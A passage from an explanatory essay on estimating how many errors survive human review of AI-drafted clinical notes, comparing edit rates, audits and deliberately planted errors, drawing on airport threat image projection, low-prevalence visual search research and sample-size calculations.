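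With planted errors, the hospital knows about the hard ones even when nobody finds them. This helps only if it plants some hard ones.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted errors on a much larger scale than hospitals. Many use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added picture. A message also appears when she misses a fictional threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar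 monitors and industrial inspectors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. This is good evidence that hit rates on planted threats partly measure how well people detect real ones.

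The exact percentages are less trustworthy. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who finds 90% of planted images will find 90% of real threats. An airport can still use the hit rate to compare screeners, but a hospital that divides by $d$ needs an accurate percentage. If planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the hospital's estimate of retained errors will be too low.

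Planted threats may be too easy to detect because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for these signs, their hit rate measures how well they spot fakes.

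A planted error in a note can also look fake. If software changes a dose to 50 mg in the plan but leaves 15 mg in the medication list, the reviewer may notice the contradiction without knowing the right dose. Other planted errors can be too hard to catch, for example if the clinician who writes them picks details that appear nowhere in the chart. One check is to mix planted errors with natural ones from an audit and ask other clinicians to tell them apart. If they do no better than guessing, the planted errors at least look realistic. Comparing detection rates for the two kinds would be better still.

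Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors that are reused. At the airport, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A hospital would probably need to replace its errors faster, since a doctor who learns that a swapped dose in one note was planted may remember it.

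Comparing individual screeners in the airport data also took many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. In the early periods, each screener needed about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7. By the last period, when most screeners found nearly all the images, each needed 189. If 2% of notes had a planted error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about two a week and take roughly a year to reach 100. A department that signs 3,000 notes a month would see 60 in that time. The method can therefore estimate a department's detection rate fairly quickly, but it is a poor way to identify careless doctors.

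### Rare errors and the effect of planting on attention

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) brought the low-prevalence effect to wide attention by reporting that the rarity of a target leads to "disturbingly inaccurate performance". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

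People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Either explanation could apply to a doctor reading her fortieth accurate draft of the day, although searching a picture for a knife is quite different from comparing a sentence with her memory of a visit.

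Planting errors makes them more common, so it may change the detection rate the hospital wants to measure. If 10% of drafts are already wrong, adding errors to another 2% makes little difference. But if only 0.5% are wrong, adding the same 2% makes errors five times as common, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them.

If the hospital keeps planting errors, the higher detection rate is the true one for as long as it does, and patients benefit. If it stops after a month, the estimate may be too high for the rest of the year.

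The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of error that the hospital plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. In some blocks, they added trials that always contained a target, and revealed it after the student responded. Students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. When there were two targets, T and O, and all the added trials contained the same one, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the added trials, and eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter.

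If doctors behave the same way, a hospital that plants only wrong doses will make them better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing missing symptoms. Its measured detection rate would rise, and it would become more confident, mistakenly, that doctors catch omissions. This is a long way to extrapolate from letters on a screen, but planting a variety of errors is an easy precaution.

Planting too many errors can make reviewers see errors that aren't there. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% and told their participants so, reasoning that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Compared with having two people read each image, this increased both correct detections and false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent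 targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. For a doctor reviewing drafts, a false alarm could mean changing a correct dose to a wrong one. Planting errors in 2% of drafts would be much less likely to cause this than planting them in 40%.

Doctors who know about the programme may search for planted errors. This isn't necessarily bad, since searching for a planted wrong dose means checking doses, which they should do anyway. A more likely problem is that they stop reading once they have found one. Buser and colleagues mention a similar risk at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. A doctor who corrects a planted error therefore shouldn't learn that it was planted until she has finished the note.

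### Known questions among AI-written ones

Duolingo, the language-learning company, uses known items to check the people who review AI-written test questions. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for its English test. Human experts design the questions, and an AI system generates them in large numbers. After an automatic check of length, grammar and spelling, human reviewers edit, pass or reject each question. A second group then reviews the questions for fairness and bias.

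The company counts how many questions pass unchanged, pass after editing, or fail. For a question with several parts, it records which parts the reviewer edited. According to von Davier and colleagues, heavy editing or frequent rejection may mean the AI system has a systematic weakness, and a reviewer who passes everything may need more training.

That reviewer might instead have received a good batch of questions. Duolingo periodically puts calibrated items into the review pool to measure reviewers' accuracy and consistency. If the reviewer passes every ordinary question but judges the calibrated items correctly, her high pass rate probably reflects good questions. If she also passes bad calibrated items, she needs the training.

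This is a working example of the method applied to human review of AI drafts. But von Davier and colleagues, who work at Duolingo, describe the calibrated items only briefly and give no accuracy figures for them, so it is hard to judge how closely the items resemble the faults the AI system actually produces.

Test questions also suit the method better than medical notes do. No patient's care depends on a test question, and the company can keep a question with a planted error out of the test whatever the reviewer decides. Questions that pass review go through a pilot with test takers before they count toward scores, and the answers can reveal some faults that reviewers missed, such as a second correct answer.

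### Planting something that isn't there

Creating a realistic omission is harder than deleting a sentence from a draft. The missing fact must be in the source, must matter, and must not appear elsewhere in the draft. If software removes a penicillin allergy from the allergy list but leaves it in the history, the hospital is testing whether doctors notice a misplaced fact rather than a missing one.

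Omissions are also difficult to score. A doctor who leaves a wrong dose in a note has almost certainly missed it, but one who doesn't restore a missing symptom may have decided that it was unimportant. Counting that decision as a miss would make the detection rate too low and the estimate of retained errors too high. The hospital can reduce this problem by planting only omissions that two clinicians agree any careful reviewer would restore. These would be fairly serious, such as missing allergies and urgent symptoms, so the result wouldn't apply to minor gaps.

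If these difficulties lead a hospital to plant only wrong words and numbers, its detection rate will exclude omissions, which were the most common error in the Davis pilot's drafts.

### False statements in patients' records

The strongest reason not to plant errors in live notes is that someone might act on them. A fake image planted in a baggage X-ray disappears when the bag moves on, but a nurse may read a medical note a minute after the doctor signs it. The doctor may also act before signing, by ordering the planted 50 mg dose she has just read in the draft.

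Even a good removal step will fail occasionally. If the hospital plants 60 errors a month and reviewers miss 36 of them, it has to remove 432 missed errors a year. A process that works 99% of the time would leave about four in patients' records each year. At 99.9%, it would leave one every two or three years. The hospital would be introducing these errors deliberately, and a patient harmed by one could reasonably object that she did not benefit from the measurement of doctors' attention.

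To reduce the risk, the hospital can withhold each altered note from pharmacies, colleagues and the patient until a second check has compared it with the saved original. It can also avoid planting errors in notes that require immediate action. It can refuse to plant the most dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose of an opioid, but then it won't learn how often doctors catch those.

Researchers managed these risks in a study of breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with known cancers, into a hospital's screening work over nine months. An ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. The researchers gave each mammogram a fictitious name and number and kept the results out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned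 that the case was a test. None reported recognising an inserted case before then, so consenting to the study as a whole didn't reveal which cases were tests.

The researchers in that study inserted whole cases under invented names, so no real patient's record contained false information. A wrong dose planted in a visit note concerns a real patient, so the hospital should arguably get the patient's consent as well as the doctor's. Doctors are more likely to agree if the hospital promises not to use the results to discipline anyone. The small number of planted errors per doctor is another reason to make that promise.

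### Live work, simulations and old cases

A hospital can also measure detection without altering live notes. It can have doctors review drafts about invented patients, as in the patient-message study, where four of 18 drafts contained errors. Or it can copy a past case, plant an error in the old AI draft, and give a doctor the altered draft with the original source material.

| Method | What the reviewer is doing | Main weakness | Risk to patients |
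|---|---|---|---|
| Live planting | Ordinary work on her own patients | The hospital can't safely plant the worst errors | A planted error may survive in the record |
| Simulation | Reviewing invented cases as part of a test | Errors are usually much more common than in real work | None |
| Copies of past cases | Reviewing real cases, often a colleague's | She may not remember the visit | Loss of privacy |

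Evans and colleagues measured how much the setting can affect detection. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% of the same cancers missed in ordinary work. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that half of the laboratory cases had cancer, compared with about 1% in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways too, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

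A hospital might have a corrective edit rate of 4% and reviewers who detect 70% of errors in ordinary work. If it used the laboratory's detection rate of 88% to estimate retained errors, the estimate would be less than a third of the true figure.

Making a simulation more realistic takes much more reviewing time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. If only 2% of drafts contained a planted error, reviewing enough drafts to include 60 errors would take 225 hours. At the error rate in the patient-message simulation, which is about 11 times as high, it would take about 20 hours, but making errors that common is likely to change how carefully people read.

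Copies of past cases are most realistic for documents such as discharge summaries, where the reviewer often wouldn't have known the patient anyway. A doctor reviewing a copy of a visit note has no memory of the conversation to check it against, so omissions are harder to notice than in real work.

Evans and colleagues mixed copied cases with live work, and some hospitals could do the same with messages. If a team of nurses answers questions from thousands of patients, an invented patient's question and a flawed AI draft reply could go into the shared queue without seeming odd. The system would intercept the reply, and no real patient's record would change. This wouldn't work for visit notes, because a doctor would realize she had never met the patient.

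## Reading edit rates together with audits and planted errors

Teams A and B each correct an error in 40 of every 1,000 drafts, although 5% of team A's drafts are wrong and 40% of team B's. An auditor who reads 100 *uncorrected drafts* from each team (drafts in which the reviewer corrected no error, even if she changed the wording) should find about one error at team A and 37 or 38 at team B. If the hospital also plants 30 errors in each team's drafts, team A's reviewers will correct about 24 and team B's about three.

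Either result is enough to tell these teams apart. Each also leads to the draft error rate $q$, by a different route. With planted errors, dividing team B's corrective edit rate $e$ by its detection rate gives 4%/10%, or 40%. If the auditor finds errors in a share $r$ of the uncorrected drafts, then

$$q = e + r(1 - e)$$

For team B, this is 4% plus 37.5% of the other 96%, which is again 40%. A hospital that does both gets two estimates of the same quantity, and a large gap between them means at least one measurement is wrong.

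### A pair that is harder to separate

At team D, 6.7% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them. Its corrective edit rate is therefore 4%, the same as team A's, but errors remain in 2.7% of its documents, compared with 1% of team A's.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the sample needed from each of two groups to tell two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart:

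$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two proportions. Setting $z_{\alpha}$ to 1.960 gives a 5% chance of announcing a difference between identical teams. Setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance, called the *power*, of noticing the difference if it is real. For planted errors, the proportions are the detection rates of 80% and 60%:

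$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} + 0.842\sqrt{0.16 + 0.24}\right)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 81.2$$

So each team needs 82 planted errors. For an audit, the proportions are the shares of uncorrected drafts that are wrong, and the same formula gives 975 drafts per team.

| | Planted errors | Audited uncorrected drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital compares | Share corrected | Share wrong |
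| Team A | 80% | 1.04% |
| Team D | 60% | 2.78% |
| Sample needed per team | 82 | 975 |
| Expected result, team A | 66 corrected | 10 wrong |
| Expected result, team D | 49 corrected | 27 wrong |

The audit needs 975 documents per team, about 12 times the 82 planted errors, because nearly all documents at both teams are correct. At 20 minutes each, an auditor would need 325 hours per team. Planting errors takes much less time, but if they are planted in 2% of drafts, 82 errors require 4,100 drafts. A department that signs 3,000 notes a month would need about six weeks to produce that many.

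Comparing the draft error rates directly, by auditing a random sample of all drafts before review, would be even harder, because distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 6.7% error rate takes about 3,100 drafts per team.

The hospital can use the planted errors to estimate how often reviewers catch similar errors, but it can't tell from that how many errors the drafts contain unless it also knows $e$. The audit estimates how many errors remain in uncorrected documents, including any that reviewers introduced. It doesn't cover the 4% of documents that reviewers corrected, which may contain a second error, so the auditor should read some of those too.

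The two samples give about equally precise estimates of retained errors. If team A's reviewers correct 66 of 82 planted errors, between 0.6% and 1.7% of its documents still contain an error. If the auditor finds 10 errors in 975 drafts, the range is 0.5% to 1.8%. (Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in $e$.) Planting takes less work to reach this precision, provided that reviewers catch planted and natural errors equally often. The audit doesn't need that assumption, but it requires an auditor who rarely misses errors.

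Both sample sizes are minimums. Some planted errors will be impossible to score. If this happens to 10% of them at random, Hickey and colleagues' adjustment for missing data, dividing by 0.9, raises the 82 to about 91. The formula also treats every draft as independent, but drafts by the same physician tend to be alike. Taylor and colleagues report that individual physicians in the Davis pilot produced between 10 and 809 of the 7,545 notes. About one in nine notes in a random sample would come from the physician with the most notes, whose habits could noticeably change the result.

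### Four combinations and what to do about them

The next table uses 5% and 40% as the low and high draft error rates, and 10% and 80% as the low and high detection rates. It leaves out stylistic edits, which would raise every edit rate.

| Drafts and review | Edit rate | Errors in 100 uncorrected drafts | Planted errors corrected, out of 30 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors, high detection (team A) | 4% | 1 | 24 | Keep the tool and continue small audits |
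| Few errors, low detection | 0.5% | 4 or 5 | 3 | Improve the review before relying on it |
| Many errors, high detection | 32% | 12 | 24 | Fix or replace the AI system, and keep reviewing carefully |
| Many errors, low detection (team B) | 4% | 37 or 38 | 3 | Stop using the drafts, and recheck documents already signed |

A manager who ranked the four teams by edit rate would put the team with the lowest rate first, even though it leaves errors in 4.5% of its documents, more than four times team A's share.

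Careful reviewers also can't fully make up for bad drafts. The third team catches 80% of errors but still leaves them in 8% of its documents. That is nearly twice the second team's rate, even though the second team's reviewers catch only 10% of errors. In *For the record*, 7.8% of dictated notes were still wrong after checking, which is close to the third team's rate.

For the second team, telling reviewers to be more careful may not help much if errors take a long time to find. Links from each statement to its source could make checking faster. In Lijo's checking model, halving the average time to find an error also halves the errors a well-informed reviewer leaves behind, as long as the drafts are still worth checking.

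A hospital might reasonably accept the second team's errors in low-stakes documents. Lijo's *break-even defect cost* can help it decide. This is the time the tool saves per document divided by the number of extra errors it leaves per document, compared with working without AI. If the tool saves 18 minutes per document and leaves three extra errors per 100 documents, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. That may be true of a scheduling message but probably not of a medication list. A hospital also shouldn't accept errors that could kill someone in exchange for saved time.

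### When audits and planted errors disagree

A hospital has a corrective edit rate of 4%, and its reviewers correct 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90%. If they catch natural errors equally often, about 0.4% of documents still contain an error after review. An auditor who checks 400 uncorrected drafts should then find about two with errors, but finds 16.

This is unlikely to be chance. The 54 out of 60 is compatible with a detection rate as low as 80%, but even then the auditor should have found only about four errors. If the audit is right, 7.8% of the drafts were wrong and reviewers caught about half of those. At least six things could explain the disagreement:

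| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, or of different kinds | Plant errors like the 16 in other drafts and see whether reviewers miss them |
| The auditor counts things that reviewers noticed and chose to leave | Show reviewers the 16 passages among correct ones and ask what they would change |
| The auditor raises false alarms | Have a second auditor judge the 16 passages, mixed with correct ones |
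| Reviewers can tell which drafts are tests | Have an outsider plant new errors without warning the department |
| The planted and audited drafts come from different clinics or months | Compare the two results within the same clinic and month |
| Reviewers introduced the errors themselves | Look for the errors in the saved drafts |

It makes sense to start with the saved drafts and the second auditor, because those checks need only the 16 passages and take a few hours. The auditor's standard is especially suspect, because changing the instructions alone made a large difference to the count in Fox and colleagues' study.

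If these checks confirm the 16 errors, the hospital can plant 60 similar ones. If reviewers catch only about half of them, they probably scored well before because the earlier planted errors were too easy to spot. If they still catch 90%, the hospital should check whether reviewers can tell which errors are planted, or whether the audited drafts came from somewhere with less careful review.

People who write test material sometimes misjudge what will be difficult. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations that included details AI scribes tend to get wrong. Their panel upheld at least one error in 18.3% of the notes from these invented consultations, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations. The recordings probably contained other difficulties, such as unclear speech, that nobody had thought to write into the invented consultations. Although this study tested AI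 scribes, a clinician who plants errors for reviewers to find could easily misjudge how hard they are to spot.

Where the hospital plants an error also matters. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, 65% of the fictional threats projected onto loose items in a tray looked fake or implausible, compared with 8% of those projected onto a bag. If reviewers catch nearly all the errors planted in one section of a note, the hospital should check whether those errors look out of place.

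*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why planted errors might be too easy to catch. In the experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A planted wrong dose that contradicts the next line of a note is a little like a failed check, because it alerts the reviewer. A hospital that plants mostly such errors will learn little about how its doctors handle silent ones.

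Airport security had a conflict of this kind in 2015. *Aviation Security*, a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had its local staff run covert tests of screeners, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was hard to find people the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the findings with the people running the local tests. A hospital department that plants its own errors could also have trouble keeping them secret, since the clinician who writes them may work with the doctors who review them.

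An audit can also find fewer errors than the edit rate and catch rate imply. If the edit rate is 4% and reviewers catch only 12 of 60 planted errors, an auditor should find about 17 errors in 100 uncorrected drafts. Finding only one could mean that the planted errors were too obscure. TSA reassesses any planted X-ray image that screeners frequently miss, in case it is unrealistically difficult.

Or the hospital may have mistaken stylistic edits for corrections. If reviewers corrected errors in only 0.25% of drafts, a detection rate of 20% would mean that 1.25% of drafts originally contained errors and 1% still did after review, which fits the audit. An auditor can test this by reading the original drafts of the edited documents and counting how many contained an error.

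The auditor may also be missing errors. The hospital can test this by planting known errors in copies of signed documents and giving the copies to the auditor. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, so a hospital could more than halve its apparent error rate by switching from the best AI auditor to the worst. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which combining systems would tend to increase, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

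Until the hospital finds the cause, it should act on the worse of the two results. Lijo's model supports this, at least where more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong. With his illustrative figures, a reviewer who believes the drafts are ten times better than they are wastes an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, mostly on errors that surface later, compared with seven minutes of unnecessary checking for a reviewer who believes they are ten times worse.

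### Using edit rates between audits

Once a hospital has measured its detection rate and its retained errors, edit rates become more useful in the months before the next audit.

One use of edit rates is to notice small changes early. Von Davier and colleagues mention CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts as a way to detect changes in the difficulty of Duolingo's test questions, and the same charts would work for edits. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the differences between actual and expected results. Suppose a department reviews 750 drafts a week and normally corrects 4% of them, or 30. If its corrective edit rate falls to 3.2%, it will correct about 24, which could easily happen by chance in any one week. After eight weeks, the total shortfall will be about 48 corrections, more than three times the typical random variation over that period. A shortfall that large is a good reason to plant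 errors or bring the next audit forward.

Edit rates can also help the auditor choose documents. Out of 200 documents, the auditor might pick 150 at random and 50 from doctors whose edit rates have changed most since the last audit. Only the random 150 should count toward the hospital's overall error rate, because the other 50 aren't typical. But those 50 can help the auditor find a doctor who has stopped reading the drafts, or a clinic where the drafts have got worse.

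A hospital can also compare two periods if it has shown that detection stayed the same. Suppose the corrective edit rate falls from 8% to 4% over a year, and reviewers correct 66 of 82 planted errors at both the beginning and the end. The draft error rate has probably halved, from about 10% to 5%. Allowing for chance in the planted-error results, it fell by between 42% and 57%. Managers often conclude from a falling edit rate alone that drafts have improved, but here the planted-error results support that conclusion.

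### When to measure again

A new AI model can change the number and kinds of errors in the drafts, so the hospital should repeat both measurements. The old detection rate may no longer apply, even if the new model is better. In Lijo's model, a well-informed reviewer catches 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, but only 58% when 2% are wrong, because she sensibly spends less time reading. If the hospital still assumed a 92% detection rate in the second case, it would estimate that 0.1% of its documents contained an error, when the true figure was about 0.85%.

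Hospitals may not know when the model has changed. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested and had to identify them by date. A hospital can ask its vendor to promise notice of every update, and treat a sudden jump in edits as a possible sign of an unannounced update.

When the reviewers change, the share of errors they catch needs to be estimated again. The physicians in the Davis pilot were volunteers and early adopters, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and physicians who start using the scribe because their department requires it may check the drafts differently. A new estimate is also needed when a few doctors who handle many of the drafts leave.

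A heavier workload may leave less time for each draft even if the reviewers and the AI system stay the same. At the software company where pull requests tripled, the share that no person reviewed also nearly tripled. A hospital could decide in advance to plant a new set of errors whenever the number of drafts per doctor rises by, say, a quarter.

A new type of document needs its own audit and planted errors. The three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made errors in 28.3% of notes from American clinic visits, well below their rate for the recorded British consultations. The share of errors that doctors catch could also differ, especially between notes on their own visits and discharge summaries for colleagues' patients.

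When its auditors change, the hospital should also compare how the old and new ones score before it interprets a change in its results. According to GAO, pass rates in TSA's annual screener tests dipped in 2010. Officials attributed the dip to the agency's own staff, who had taken over from an outside contractor and scored less flexibly. Having the old and new auditors judge the same 50 documents would reveal a large difference like this.

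Detection can fall even if nothing else changes. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who checked an AI system's work at first but stopped after it kept doing well. Planting a few errors every month would let a hospital notice such a decline without waiting for another change to prompt a new measurement. A department that plants 60 a month could replace its estimate of the detection rate roughly every six weeks and audit less often.
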